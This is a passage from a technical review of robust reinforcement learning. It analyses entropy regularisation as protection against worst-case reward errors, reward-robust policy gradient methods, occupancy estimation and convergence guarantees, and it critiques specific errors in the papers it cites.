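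To find the worst cuts, maximise the loss Σ_s ν(s)c(s) subject to this condition. At the maximum, e^(c(s)/τ) must be proportional to ν(s), which means that c(s) = τ log ν(s) + k for some constant k. Substituting this into the condition gives e^(k/τ)/N = e^(ε/τ), so k = τ log N + ε and

c(s) = τ log(Nν(s)) + ε.

The adversary lowers rewards in states that get more than an equal share of the visits and, if ε = 0, raises them in the others. The same calculation works for the entropy of the action probabilities and for the joint entropy of states and actions. With n actions:

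| Entropy | Loss per step, apart from ε | Worst cut, apart from ε |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | τ(log n − average H(π_s)) | τ log(nπ_s(a)) |
| State | τ(log N − H(ν)) | τ log(Nν(s)) |
| State-action | τ(log(Nn) − H(ν)), with ν over pairs | τ log(Nnν(s, a)) |

The worst-case rewards that Ashlag and colleagues give for state and state-action entropy lack the terms τ log N and τ log(Nn), much as their reward for policy entropy lacks τ log n. Without these terms and with ε = 0, their worst-case reward would be at least as high as R0 everywhere, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. Their robust returns are correct. For state entropy, they also divide the reward cut in each state unevenly among the actions, in inverse proportion to the action probabilities. Any division with the right average lowers the return by the same amount, and an equal cut for all actions avoids dividing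 by zero when the policy never takes one of them.

Because c(s) is an average over the policy's actions, the uncertainty set changes with the policy, but this is as harmless here as it was for policy entropy. Restricting the set to reward functions whose cuts are the same for all actions in a state removes the dependence on the policy and leaves every policy's worst case unchanged. State entropy therefore protects against a fixed, coupled set of errors in the rewards of states, but it gives no additional protection against an error that affects only an action the agent relies on. Joint entropy protects against both kinds of error, and its penalty is the sum of the state-entropy and policy-entropy penalties at the same temperature.

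A uniform distribution is often an odd reference for how often states are visited. In the two-route example with τ = 0.5 and ε = 0, the best policy goes to A with probability 0.55 and has a guarantee of 7.82. The worst case lowers both uncertain rewards to 0.80 and raises the start state's reward by 0.60, although that reward is certain. Brekelmans and colleagues allow any reference occupancy ν0, and the worst cut is then τ log(ν/ν0). One could take ν0 from the data used to fit the reward. The penalty would then be heaviest for policies that spend their time where data was scarce, which is where a fitted reward is most likely to be wrong.

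### Low and high temperatures

Ashlag and colleagues also show that, for a fixed budget ε, the set grows with the temperature, and they work out its limits. As τ approaches zero, the condition becomes c(s) ≤ ε in every state. As τ goes to infinity, it becomes a limit on the plain average over states:

(1/N) Σ_s c(s) ≤ ε.

They describe the two limits as similar to an L∞ and an L1 constraint. The first description is apt, since each state's reward can fall by ε regardless of the others. To see what the second means, consider a cut in one state with all other rewards unchanged. The largest such cut is

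τ log(1 + N(e^(ε/τ) − 1)).

With 100 states and ε = 0.05, the adversary can reduce a single state's reward by at most 0.05 at very low temperatures, 1.22 at τ = 0.5 and close to 5 at very high temperatures. A high temperature therefore allows the adversary to concentrate the whole reduction on one state, as an L1 ball does.

Unlike an L1 ball, which counts increases in reward as errors, the uncertainty set in the high-temperature limit allows an increase in one state to offset a further decrease in another. The set is unbounded, and any policy that doesn't visit all states equally has a worst-case return of −∞. An agent trained at a very high temperature ignores the nominal reward and spreads its visits as evenly as the environment permits.

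As with policy entropy, a set with a budget of zero excludes some simple errors. It contains no reward function that is lower in one state and unchanged elsewhere, whatever the temperature.

### Why policy entropy overlooks a blocked route

An agent with a policy-entropy bonus varies its actions but may still stay close to one route. It is not penalized for depending on a state if its actions there are random enough or if only one action is available. The worst cuts in the table above reflect this, since they depend on π_s under policy entropy but on how often the agent visits s under state entropy.

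In the two-route example, the two entropies give different weight to a single choice. The only decision is at the start, and the start state has one discounted visit, so policy entropy adds τ times the entropy of that choice to the return. State entropy includes the nine visits that follow, so it adds 9τ times the same quantity, plus a constant. At τ = 0.5, 86 per cent of runs go to A under policy entropy and 55 per cent under state entropy. The worst-case returns of these policies on the disc of radius 0.5 are 4.96 and 5.40, and the second is almost exactly the optimum. Policy entropy would need a temperature of 4.5 to produce the same mixture. In a larger problem, a temperature that high would also make the agent act almost at random in every state where actions matter, including those where one wrong step loses a lot of reward.

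Ashlag and colleagues also claim robustness to spatially correlated changes, such as an obstacle that affects a whole neighbourhood. But relabelling the states leaves the uncertainty set unchanged, so errors in two adjacent states are no more likely to occur together than errors in two distant ones. Spreading visits over the whole space still helps against a local change, because few routes pass through any one place. If errors are known to cluster, however, an ellipsoid with positive correlations between neighbouring states describes them better.

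The k-nearest-neighbour entropy estimator may restore some of the missing information about how far apart states are. It rewards the agent for the distance from each sampled state to its k-th nearest sampled neighbour. With a limited number of samples, the agent gains more from two routes that are far apart than from two that run side by side.

### Walls, scattered obstacles and moved goals

Ashlag and colleagues tested the idea on a grid world and a simulated robot arm. They compared agents with no regulariser, with policy entropy, and with state entropy plus some policy entropy to keep training stable. For each method they used the largest coefficient that reduced nominal performance by less than 5 per cent. They evaluated every policy on 200 episodes and repeated the whole procedure with 25 random seeds.

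In the grid world, the agent crosses an empty 8 × 8 grid from the top left to the bottom right and gets a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. After training, they changed the grid in three ways:

| Change at test time | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A vertical wall six squares long in a random column | State entropy clearly best |
| Seven single squares blocked at random | Both entropies beat no regulariser, policy entropy slightly ahead |
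| Goal moved to a random square | Policy entropy helps, state entropy helps more |

The robot arm had to push a puck to a target. At test time, three blocks, each 3 cm wide, stood between the puck's starting point and the target. An episode counted as a success if the puck ended within 0.1 of the target. State entropy again did substantially better than the other two methods. With the blocks in place, the success rate rose with temperature and then levelled off.

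The state-entropy agents also had a policy-entropy bonus, so the combination could have been responsible for their results. To test this, Ashlag and colleagues took an agent trained with both bonuses and continued training it for 2 million steps with state entropy alone. The agent's policy entropy dropped sharply, but its return, state entropy and success rate with the obstacle stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the variety of routes matters more than randomness in individual actions, at least once the agent has learned those routes.

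The experiments are a weaker test of the duality theorem, because walls and blocks change the transitions, not the reward. Only moving the goal changes the reward, and even there the entropy set isn't the most natural explanation of the result. An adversary with an ordinary L1 ball of radius at least 1 would delete the reward at the goal and leave every agent with nothing, whereas in the actual test there is always a reward somewhere. With fixed transitions, the uncertainty set that describes this test consists of one reward function per possible goal, and a policy's robust return is its occupancy of the least visited square. Maximising that return means covering the whole grid. Maximising state entropy does something close to that, so its advantage is expected, though the test measured success on random goals rather than on the worst one.

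### Transitions and risk

For changed transitions, Ashlag and colleagues offer a lower bound in place of an exact result. Let ν̃ be the policy's state distribution under the altered kernel, and consider all kernels for which

(1/N) Σ_s (ν(s)/ν̃(s))^(1/τ) ≤ e^(ε/τ).

The worst-case return per step over these kernels is at least

exp(E[log R0] − τ(log N − H(ν)) − ε),

where the expectation is over the policy's visits under the nominal kernel. The proof rewrites the return under the new kernel as a weighted average over the old visits and moves the logarithm inside the average, by Jensen's inequality. What remains is a reward-robust problem in which log(ν/ν̃) plays the part of the cut.

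The logarithm requires positive rewards. If the agent visits any state with a reward of zero, E[log R0] is −∞ and the bound is zero, which is trivial when no reward is negative. This happens in the two-route example and in the grid world, where every square except the goal has a reward of zero. The bound therefore can't explain the result with the walls. It is also loose in simple cases. If every reward is 1, the return per step is 1 under any kernel, but the bound is below 1 whenever the agent visits some states more often than others.

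As the previous section noted, no entropy bonus can solve a transition-robust problem exactly. Ashlag and colleagues prove this with the same kind of constant reward, for which the penalty would have to be zero. Adding policy entropy at the same temperature leaves the set of kernels unchanged and weakens the bound. They do not conclude that policy entropy is harmful, since it often helped in their experiments.

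Entropy regularisation can do harm if the designer cares about unlucky runs. For any temperature, Ashlag and colleagues construct a decision process in which the regularised agent's conditional value-at-risk is worse than the unregularised agent's by an arbitrarily large amount. The construction needs only two options with nearly equal average returns. For example, one option could give 10 for certain, while the other gives 19.9 nine times out of ten and −80.1 otherwise, an average of 9.9. An unregularised agent takes the certain 10. An agent with a temperature well above 0.1 takes the gamble almost half the time, because the entropy bonus for mixing the options outweighs the small loss in average return. About 5 per cent of its runs then end at −80.1, so its average over the worst 5 per cent of runs is close to −80, compared with 10 for the unregularised agent.

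The process is chosen after the temperature, so the theorem doesn't show that a given temperature is harmful in a given task. But the mechanism is ordinary and not specific to entropy. Any penalty that favors dividing visits between two branches can push the agent into the riskier one.

### The number of runs behind each estimate

An agent that learns from samples has to estimate its state entropy, and Ashlag and colleagues found that the benefit of using it depends on how many runs go into each estimate. In the robot task, they kept the batch at 32 runs, divided it into groups of different sizes, and estimated entropy separately for each group. With small groups, state entropy could do worse than policy entropy when the obstacle was present. With four runs per estimate, the confidence interval for state entropy still included the average result for policy entropy.

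They give two explanations. One is that entropy is harder to estimate than the return. In a state space with D dimensions, the error of the nearest-neighbour entropy estimate shrinks like n^(−1/D) in the number of runs n, while the error in the estimated return shrinks like n^(−1/2). In six dimensions, halving the entropy error takes 64 times as many runs, compared with four times as many for the return error. However, for the robot task they computed the entropy from the puck's two coordinates, and for D = 2 the two rates are the same, so the slower rate can hardly explain this result, though it is a problem for high-dimensional tasks.

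The other explanation is more convincing. If each estimate uses a single run, the agent maximises the variety within a run and has no reason to vary its behaviour between runs. In a 2 × 6 grid from their paper, the best policy under such an estimate is deterministic and winds through as many squares as possible on its way to the goal. In the two-route example, every run spends a tenth of its discounted time in the start state and the rest in A or B, so its entropy is 0.33 whichever route it takes. Mixing the routes therefore does not raise a single-run estimate, and the agent always goes to A. If the agent instead splits its runs evenly between the routes, estimates from two runs capture on average half of the entropy from the choice of route, and estimates from four runs capture 78 per cent.

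Nominal performance in the robot task hardly changed with the number of runs per estimate, so a designer who monitors only the training return would not notice that the protection had disappeared.

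## Policy gradient against the worst-case reward

When the uncertainty set is an L_p ball, a formula gives the worst-case reward for any policy whose occupancy measure is known. The agent still has to find the best policy, and the worst-case reward changes whenever its policy does. If a table of all state-action pairs fits in memory, a convex programme can find the best policy and its worst-case reward together. For larger problems, Gadot and colleagues use policy gradients, which need the worst-case reward only for the agent's current policy.

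### Why best responses cycle

An algorithm that alternates between computing the worst reward for the current policy and training an ordinary agent on that reward can cycle forever. In the two-route example with the disc of radius 0.5, suppose the agent starts at x = 1. The adversary uses its whole budget on A, which makes the rewards (0.5, 0.9), so the best reply is always to go to B (x = 0). The worst rewards are then (1, 0.4), and the best reply is x = 1 again. The two policies in this cycle guarantee 4.5 and 3.6, while the mixture x = 4/7, which the algorithm never reaches, guarantees 5.4.

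Each reply is optimal for a reward function that is no longer the worst case once the agent adopts that reply. Value iteration fails for the same reason. As Gadot and colleagues point out, choosing actions greedily also changes the visit frequencies, and therefore the penalty.

Averaging the replies does not reliably fix the problem. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the two policies has x = 0.5 and guarantees 5.37, which is nearly optimal only because the two routes are almost equally good. If B's nominal reward were 0.6, the replies would still alternate, and the coin toss would guarantee 4.02, less than the 4.5 from always going to A.

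### The gradient at the worst reward

A small step avoids this overshooting, but to take one the agent needs the slope of the robust return. That looks harder to compute than an ordinary policy gradient because the policy affects both the occupancy measure and the worst reward. Let d and R be the occupancy measure and worst reward before a small change in the policy, and d′ and R′ the same quantities afterwards. The robust return changes by

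⟨R′, d′⟩ − ⟨R, d⟩ = ⟨R, d′ − d⟩ + ⟨R′ − R, d′⟩.

The first term on the right is the change in return if the reward stays at R. The second term is at most zero, because R′ is the worst reward for d′. It is at least ⟨R′ − R, d′ − d⟩, because R is the worst reward for d. This lower bound is a product of two small changes, so for a small enough step it is negligible next to the first term.

This is an instance of the envelope theorem. The agent can ignore the adversary's reaction when it computes the slope, and the slope of the robust return with respect to π(a | s) is

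d(s) Q_w(s, a),

where Q_w is the ordinary Q-value under the current worst reward. Gadot and colleagues call this the reward-robust policy gradient. It differs from the usual policy gradient only in the reward function, which the agent has to recompute after every step.

The argument requires R′ to approach R as the step shrinks, which holds if every policy has a unique worst reward. An L_p ball with 1 < p < ∞ has this property because its surface is curved, but an L1 ball does not. With the diamond of radius 0.5, the optimum is the even split, where the adversary is indifferent between A and B. Gradient steps of size 0.05 from x = 1 eventually jump among 0.64, 0.46, 0.73, 0.55 and 0.37 and never settle at 0.5.

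Liu and colleagues prove a similar gradient formula for objectives that need not be linear in the occupancy measure. They assume that the agent's loss is strongly concave in the adversary's parameters, which guarantees a unique worst case. The inner product ⟨R, d⟩ is linear in R, so their result as stated doesn't cover reward-robust problems, even though they present these as a special case of their framework. Their algorithm is still useful for uncertainty sets without a formula for the worst-case reward. The adversary takes several gradient steps, projecting back onto the set each time, and then the agent takes one. For a reward-robust problem, the adversary's gradient is the occupancy measure, so the adversary lowers each reward in proportion to how often the agent collects it.

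In the two-route example, the slope in x is nine times the difference between the worst rewards in A and B. Projected ascent from x = 1 with a step size of 0.05 goes as follows:

| Updates | x | Worst rewards in A and B | Slope | Robust return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 and 0.90 | −3.60 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.51 and 0.79 | −2.53 | 5.06 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.54 and 0.70 | −1.40 | 5.31 |
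| 3 | 0.62 | 0.57 and 0.64 | −0.63 | 5.38 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.59 and 0.62 | −0.25 | 5.40 |

The policy approaches x = 4/7, or about 0.571, and both rewards approach 0.6. A step size of 0.28 would take x from 1 to 0 on the first update and back to 1 on the second, repeating the best-response cycle. Even the step size of 0.2 that worked for the nominal reward is too large here, because the slope now changes with x.

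### One update, step by step

With a known transition kernel, each update in the method of Gadot and colleagues has four steps.

1. Compute the occupancy measure. Start from any guess and repeat d(s′) ← μ(s′) + γ Σ_s d(s) P_π(s′ | s), where P_π is the transition kernel averaged over the policy's actions. Multiply the result by π(a | s) to get the occupancy of each pair.
2. Form the worst reward R_w by subtracting α(d(s, a)/‖d‖_q)^(q−1) from each nominal reward.
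3. Evaluate the policy by repeating the ordinary Bellman update with R_w as the reward. The Q-values then follow from the state values.
4. Move the policy along the gradient d(s)Q_w(s, a) and project it back onto valid probabilities.

Unlike the robust Bellman recursion, the third step doesn't take a minimum, because the adversary's choice is already fixed. It therefore doesn't need the rectangular hull. The resulting values assume one reward function for the whole problem, so they aren't the worst case for each state separately. At x = 1, for example, the worst reward function gives B a reward of 0.9 and therefore a value of 9, but the worst-case value for an agent starting in B is 4.

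Both loops converge linearly, meaning that each sweep multiplies the error by at most γ. According to Gadot and colleagues, evaluating one policy to accuracy ε takes time on the order of S²A log(1/ε) for S states and A actions, the same as without robustness. This treats γ as a constant, but the number of sweeps depends on it. Each extra decimal digit of accuracy takes about 22 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and about 229 at γ = 0.99.

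An implementation should use the formula for an action's Q-value in Gadot and colleagues' appendix, which correctly uses R0(s, a) and the next states of that particular action. The formula in their main text uses the nominal Bellman update for the whole state, which averages over actions. With that formula, going to A and going to B in the two-route example would have equal Q-values in the start state, and the agent would never learn to prefer either.

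If the kernel is unknown, the agent has to estimate d from its own runs. The worst-case reward has to reflect what the agent does across many runs, so estimating d from a single run causes the same problem as with state entropy. Suppose the agent computes the worst reward from one run and scores the same run with it. A run to A appears to put all its visits in A and scores 4.5, while a run to B scores 3.6, so the agent learns to always go to A and has no protection against the worst case. If it takes the worst reward from a separate run instead, it settles at x = 0.6, close to the optimum.

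### The learned frequency network

For problems too large for a table, Gadot and colleagues propose an actor-critic algorithm. One neural network represents the policy (the actor) and another estimates Q-values (the critic). They add a third network that estimates visit frequencies. In each round, the agent collects a batch of transitions with its current policy and updates the three networks in turn. The critic learns from the nominal reward minus a penalty calculated from the estimated visit frequencies. The policy has to change more slowly than the other two networks. Otherwise the agent responds to the worst reward for an old policy, which caused the cycle.

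The frequency network learns from single transitions. For a move from s to the next state s′, the printed rule is

d(s) ← d(s) + η[μ(s) + γ d(s′) − d(s)],

where η is a step size and μ(s) is 1 if s is the first state of a run and 0 otherwise. The estimate for s thus depends on the estimate for the state after it. But in the flow equation, the occupancy of a state comes from the states before it. The printed rule is the update for a value function, with μ in the place of the reward, and it converges to the expected discounted number of run starts that still lie ahead of s.

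In the two-route example, no run returns to the start state, so the rule converges to 1 for the start state and 0 for A and B, whatever the policy. The correct occupancies are 1, 9x and 9(1−x). With zeros in A and B, the penalty on both routes disappears and the agent always goes to A, as it would without robustness.

The slip probably comes from the notation. Gadot and colleagues state the recursion as d ← μ + γP_π d, which is correct only if P_π is transposed. Their convergence proof puts d on the left of the matrix, which correctly sums over predecessors. The slip therefore doesn't affect the gradient theorem or the method for known kernels.

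It is unclear whether the error affected Gadot and colleagues' large experiments. They write that their code is available, but their appendix contains no link to it, and there appears to be no public repository. If the code follows the printed rule, the agent did not use frequency regularisation. Its penalty would instead have depended on how soon the next run starts or been concentrated near the starting states, depending on how the code treats the end of a run. Anyone who implements the algorithm should first check the frequency network against exact occupancies on a small problem.

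The printed algorithm also has an error in its policy step, which multiplies Q by the gradient of π(a | s). For actions sampled from the policy, it should use the gradient of log π(a | s), as the standard policy gradient implementation in the experiments does. The algorithm also omits a step for computing the norm ‖d‖_q, which the penalty requires. The norm can be estimated from samples, because the sum of d^q over all pairs equals 1/(1−γ) times the average of d^(q−1) over the agent's discounted visits.

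### Random tables, Mountain Car and Ant

Gadot and colleagues ran their first experiment, the test with correlated Gaussian errors described earlier, on random decision processes with 5, 10 and 15 states, five actions and γ = 0.99. The kernel was known, so the L2 ball's better result did not depend on the frequency network.

When the reward errors are Gaussian, a fixed policy's return is Gaussian too. Its average over the worst 5 per cent, by which they compared the sets, is therefore close to

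⟨R0, d⟩ − 2.06 √(dᵀΣd),

which is the robust return for a covariance ellipsoid of radius 2.06. The experiment thus measured how well two simpler sets stand in for this ellipsoid. A policy trained on the ellipsoid itself would have shown how much both of them lose, but Gadot and colleagues did not include one. They also list a single random seed, so the result could partly reflect the particular processes they drew.

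The second experiment used two simulated control tasks. In Mountain Car, a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, and in Ant, a four-legged robot has to run forward. Gadot and colleagues added their penalty to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy, without changing PPO's settings. They compared this with standard PPO and PPO with domain randomisation. They trained for 200,000 steps in Mountain Car and a million in Ant, with ten random seeds per method.

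| | Mountain Car | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Added penalty per step | 0.5 × force², if the force is within ±r | y², if the sideways position y is within ±r |
| r in training | 1 | 1 |
| r in testing | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 |
| Radius α | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Domain randomisation trained on values of r drawn uniformly from the test range, while the other two methods trained only on r = 1. Gadot and colleagues report that their method beat both alternatives in both tasks when r was far from 1. This is a good result because domain randomisation had trained on the test rewards, but the experiment's design makes it hard to attribute the result to robustness.

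In standard Mountain Car, the force always lies between −1 and 1. If Gadot and colleagues kept this limit, the training penalty applied to every action. Test values of r above 1 would then change nothing, and values below 1 would only remove penalties. Every policy would earn at least as much under every test reward as under the training reward, so the test would contain no harmful errors.

The Ant test does contain harmful errors, since an ant that runs at y = 3 gets no penalty in training but loses 9 per step when r = 4. But an ant that runs along y = 0 isn't penalised for any r. The safest policy for these rewards is therefore to keep to one line, whereas frequency regularisation encourages the agent to spread out. The size of the errors doesn't match the theory either. In a table of rewards, a ball of radius α limits the change in each reward to at most α, but the tests change some rewards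 by up to 0.5 in Mountain Car and 16 in Ant.

Gadot and colleagues also found that their agent beat plain PPO under the nominal reward. No policy can beat the nominal optimum, so PPO must have fallen short of it. They suggest that regularisation can improve average performance, which is plausible, but that improvement, rather than robustness, might then explain the gains under the altered rewards. Separating the two explanations would require comparing their agent with one trained using an exploration bonus tuned to reach the same nominal return, and testing on rewards drawn from the uncertainty set.

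### Estimating occupancy at scale

Swapping the two states in the frequency update, so that it changes d(s′) and uses d(s) as its source, also fails, because the flow equation sums the contributions of all predecessors while the swapped update averages them. In the two-route example, a tenth of the discounted arrivals at A come from the start state and the rest come from A itself. The swapped update therefore converges to the solution of d(A) = 0.9(0.1 + 0.9 d(A)), which is 0.47. It gives the same value for B, and neither value depends on how often the agent chooses each route.

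Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, solve this problem by estimating the ratio ω(s, a), which is a state-action pair's share of the agent's discounted visits divided by its share of a fixed dataset. If the data come from a policy with x = 0.5 and the agent has x = 0.8, the ratio is 1.6 in A and 0.4 in B. In each round of estimation, every recorded transition passes the current weight of its pair, multiplied by γ, to the next pair, and the starting pairs receive the remaining 1−γ. Weights that arrive at the same pair are added, as the flow equation requires.

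Each exact round provably multiplies the KL divergence from the true ratio by at most γ. In large problems, a standard learner such as a neural network or boosted decision trees fits the new ratio after each round. The learner must be able to represent only the final ratio, not all the intermediate ones, which is a weaker requirement than most similar methods have.

The worst reward for a plain L2 ball depends on d itself, so the ratio alone isn't enough. It is enough for a weighted L2 ball whose weights are the data shares. By the weighted-ball formula, the worst cut is then

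α ω(s, a)/√(average of ω² over the data).

These weights also suit a reward fitted to the same data, because they allow larger errors where data is scarce. The ratio also helps in continuous problems, where d is a density whose size depends on the units of measurement. Changing from metres to centimetres would alter the effective radius of a plain ball but leaves ω unchanged.

The ratio exists only if the data cover every pair the agent visits. For incomplete data, Van der Laan and Kallus count only the visits before the agent first leaves the covered region, which gives a lower bound on the return if no reward is negative. A robust agent can't always rely on this bound, because the adversary may cut rewards below zero. The agent also must re-estimate the ratio after every policy update, while Van der Laan and Kallus's guarantees are for one fixed policy.

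*Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026) takes a related approach to continuous states. It represents the occupancy measure as a combination of learned features and checks the flow equation with a set of test functions of the state. Each recorded transition contributes the product of a feature at the current state-action pair and a test function at the next state, so the flow again runs in the correct direction, from predecessor to successor. The method doesn't need a transition model.

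*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) addresses both estimation and exploration. Its agent maximises a concave function of the occupancy measure, using the function's gradient as the reward at each update. For the objective ⟨R0, d⟩ − α‖d‖_q, this gradient is the worst-case reward, so the reward-robust policy gradient belongs to the same family of methods.

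They assume that transition probabilities have the form φ(s, a)ᵀ M ψ(s′), with known features φ and ψ and an unknown matrix M. The distribution of states at the next step then depends on the current step only through the average of φ, a short list of numbers that the agent can estimate from a moderate number of runs. Averaging φ over stored runs would describe the old policies that produced them, so in a second version of the algorithm the agent uses regression on those runs to estimate the averages for its current policy. This reduces the number of runs needed for accuracy ε from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/ε², though an error that depends on the class of policies remains.

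These guarantees don't yet extend to norm balls. Lin and colleagues require the pseudo-reward of a state-action pair to depend only on the occupancy of that pair or of a limited number of pairs. A smoothed entropy bonus for the visits at each time step meets this condition, but the worst reward in an L2 ball violates it because the norm in its denominator depends on every pair the agent visits.

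## Convergence guarantees and their conditions

In the two-route example, policy gradient against the worst-case reward came close to the best mixture within a few updates. Gadot and colleagues prove that, for L_p balls with 1 < p < ∞, it also doesn't get stuck in larger problems at a policy that no small change improves when a much better one exists. This result holds more widely than they claim. For the same sets, they also claim that the gap to the best robust return shrinks like 1/k after k updates, but their proof works only for p up to 2.

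### Hidden concavity

A function is concave if the straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. Every local maximum of such a function is a global maximum, because some direction leads uphill from any point below the maximum. The return is not concave in the policy. Suppose that at every step in A, the agent takes an action with reward 1 with probability y and an action with reward 0 otherwise. Its nominal return is 9xy + 8.1(1−x). The policy x = y = 0 earns 8.1 and x = y = 1 earns 9, but the policy halfway between them, x = y = 0.5, earns only 6.3.

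Averaging the occupancy measures of the same two policies works better. It gives the policy x = 0.5, y = 1, under which the agent divides its visits equally between A and B, always takes the good action in A, and earns 8.55. For any uncertainty set, the robust return is concave in the occupancy measure d. A function that becomes concave after a change of variables has hidden concavity.

To carry this back to policies, let d* be the occupancy measure of the best robust policy π*, and move a small fraction t of the way from d to d*. By concavity, the robust return rises by at least t times the gap. In state s, the move changes the policy by about

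t · (d*(s)/d(s)) · (π*(·|s) − π(·|s)).

If d(s) is not much smaller than d*(s), a small change in the policy is enough, and the gradient detects the improvement.

Gradient dominance makes this precise. Write F(π) for the robust return and F* for its maximum. Then

F* − F(π) ≤ M · max over π′ of ⟨∇F(π), π′ − π⟩, with M = max over s of d*(s)/d(s).

The right-hand side is M times the largest gain that the gradient predicts from moving to any other policy. If M is finite and the gradient predicts no gain, the policy is globally optimal. Gadot and colleagues refer to a "mismatch coefficient" without defining it, but the term usually means M.

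The proof takes a few lines. Let R_w be the worst reward for π. The best robust policy earns at least F* under R_w, so the gap is at most ⟨R_w, d*⟩ − ⟨R_w, d⟩. By a standard identity, the performance difference lemma, this equals

Σ_s d*(s) Σ_a [π*(a|s) − π(a|s)] Q_w(s, a).

Replacing π* by the best action in each state can only increase the sum and leaves no negative terms, so replacing d*(s) by M·d(s) can only increase it further. Since the slope of F with respect to π(a|s) is d(s)Q_w(s, a), the result is M times the largest predicted gain.

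This proof doesn't require the return to be linear in the adversary's choice, so it also works for uncertain transition kernels if both occupancy measures are computed under the worst kernel for π. Uncertain kernels are harder to handle than uncertain rewards because the worst kernel is difficult to find and the robust return may not be differentiable everywhere.

### States the agent rarely visits

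Gadot and colleagues assume that every state has a positive starting probability. Then d(s) is at least μ(s), and M is at most 1/((1−γ)μ_min), where μ_min is the smallest starting probability. The original two-route example violates this assumption because no run starts in A or B, and M is infinite for an agent that never goes to A. This doesn't matter in that example because A and B offer only one action each, so their terms in the sum above are zero. The only state with a choice is the start state, whose occupancy is 1 under every policy.

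The assumption matters once A also has a useless action. At x = y = 0, the slope in x is −8.1 because the agent would earn nothing in A, and the slope in y is 9x = 0 because the agent never goes there. It therefore stays at a return of 8.1, although 9 is available. If 5 per cent of runs started in A, the slope in y at x = y = 0 would be 0.5 and M would be about 18. The agent would learn to use A well and then start going there.

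With a known reward, some policy is best from every starting state, so a designer can train from such a spread of starting states without changing which policy is best. With a coupled uncertainty set, the best policy can depend on the starting distribution, so training from the spread can change which policy is best. If a fraction δ of runs starts from a different distribution, each policy's robust return changes by at most 2δr/(1−γ), where r is the largest absolute reward in the set. A small δ therefore keeps the resulting policy close to optimal for the original starting distribution, but M can then be of order 1/δ.

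### The 1/k theorem

The rate also depends on smoothness. F is β-smooth if its gradient differs between any two policies by at most β times the distance between them. A gradient step of size 1/β then can't decrease F. For the two routes and the disc of radius 0.5, the second derivative of the robust return in x is −4.5/(x² + (1−x)²)^(3/2). Its magnitude is largest at x = 0.5, which gives β ≈ 12.7. The step size of 0.05 used earlier is below 1/β ≈ 0.08. The step size of 0.2, which was too large, is above 2/β ≈ 0.16.

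Gadot and colleagues take steps of size 1/β and state the bound

F* − F(π_k) ≤ c S β (F* − F(π_0))/k,

where S is the number of states and c depends on γ and the mismatch coefficient. An accuracy of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε updates. Their proof combines a smoothness lemma with a general result by Kumar, Usmanova and colleagues (2023). An argument of this type goes as follows, where m is the distance the policy moves in one update:

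1. By smoothness, each update raises F by at least (β/2)m².
2. If the projected policy barely moves, no large gain is left nearby. The gain that the gradient predicts at the new policy is at most 2βm√(2S), where √(2S) is the greatest possible distance between two policies.
3. By gradient dominance, the new gap is at most M times this amount.
4. Combining these bounds, each update reduces the gap by at least (new gap)²/(16M²Sβ). It follows by induction that the gap after k updates is at most 32M²Sβ/k.

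This bound doesn't contain the initial gap, and the published one shouldn't either. Each update depends only on the current policy, so the published bound would also apply from any later policy. The gap would then halve every 2cSβ updates however small it already was, which is false when two routes are almost equally good. With rewards of 1 and 1 − δ and a tiny radius, the slope in x is only about 9δ, and halving the gap takes at least about β/(18δ) updates, which grows without bound as δ shrinks. The order 1/k is still correct.

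The guarantee is also very loose. For the single variable x, the same four steps give a bound of 16β/k, or 320/k with the step size of 0.05. In the earlier run, the gap fell to about 0.003 after four updates, but the bound guarantees a gap that small only after about 100,000. Progress is faster in practice because the robust return is curved near its peak, where each update removes about 60 per cent of the remaining distance.

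### Where the smoothness lemma fails

The robust return on an L_p ball is ⟨R0, d⟩ − α‖d‖_q. Gadot and colleagues claim that the norm ‖d‖_q is infinitely smooth in the policy for every p strictly between 1 and ∞. For p above 2, and so q below 2, this is wrong. Along any direction of change in the policy, the second derivative of the norm contains the term

(q−1) ‖d‖_q^(1−q) Σ_(s,a) d(s, a)^(q−2) d′(s, a)²,

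where d′ is the rate at which the occupancy changes. If an action's probability goes to zero, so does its occupancy, but d′ generally doesn't. With a negative exponent q − 2, the term grows without limit. For p = 3 in the two-route example, the curvature of the robust return is 7.1 at x = 0.5, 23 at x = 0.01 and 225 at x = 0.0001. No finite β covers all policies, so the step size 1/β in the theorem doesn't exist.

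The explicit calculation in their appendix obscures the problem because it uses p for the exponent of the norm, while the penalty has exponent q. Every p in the printed constants should be a q. The calculation also relies on a norm inequality that requires q ≥ 2, so it is valid for 1 < p ≤ 2. The theorem therefore still holds in this range, which includes the L2 ball used in their experiments on small tables.

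For p above 2, the gradient still exists and gradient dominance still holds, so there are no suboptimal local maxima. A floor on the action probabilities also restores a convergence rate. If the agent must take every action with probability at least κ, and every state has a positive starting probability, the occupancies are bounded away from zero. The constant β is then of order κ^(q−2), and the four steps above apply to the best policy that respects the floor. That policy's return is below the unrestricted optimum by an amount of order κ, so κ must be proportional to ε. The number of updates is then of order 1/ε^(3−q), which is 1/ε^1.5 for p = 3.

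The softmax parameterisation also restores smoothness by making d′ proportional to the action's probability, which cancels the negative power. But the slope then also has this probability as a factor, so a good action that the agent almost never takes receives only small updates, and gradient dominance becomes weaker. Gadot and colleagues used softmax policies in their small tabular experiments, but their theorem covers projected updates of the probabilities themselves.

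Even for p = 2, their value of β is larger than necessary. It grows like (SA)^1.5 A² for S states and A actions, because they bound the change in each occupancy separately and then add up the bounds. Bounding the whole list of occupancies at once gives

β ≤ A [2γ(r + α) + α√(SA)]/(1−γ)³,

where r is now the largest absolute nominal reward. The growth with the size of the table falls to √(SA)·A, which is smaller by a factor of 250 for ten states and five actions. The factor 1/(1−γ)³ remains, so moving from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by about a thousand.

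### Balls with kinks

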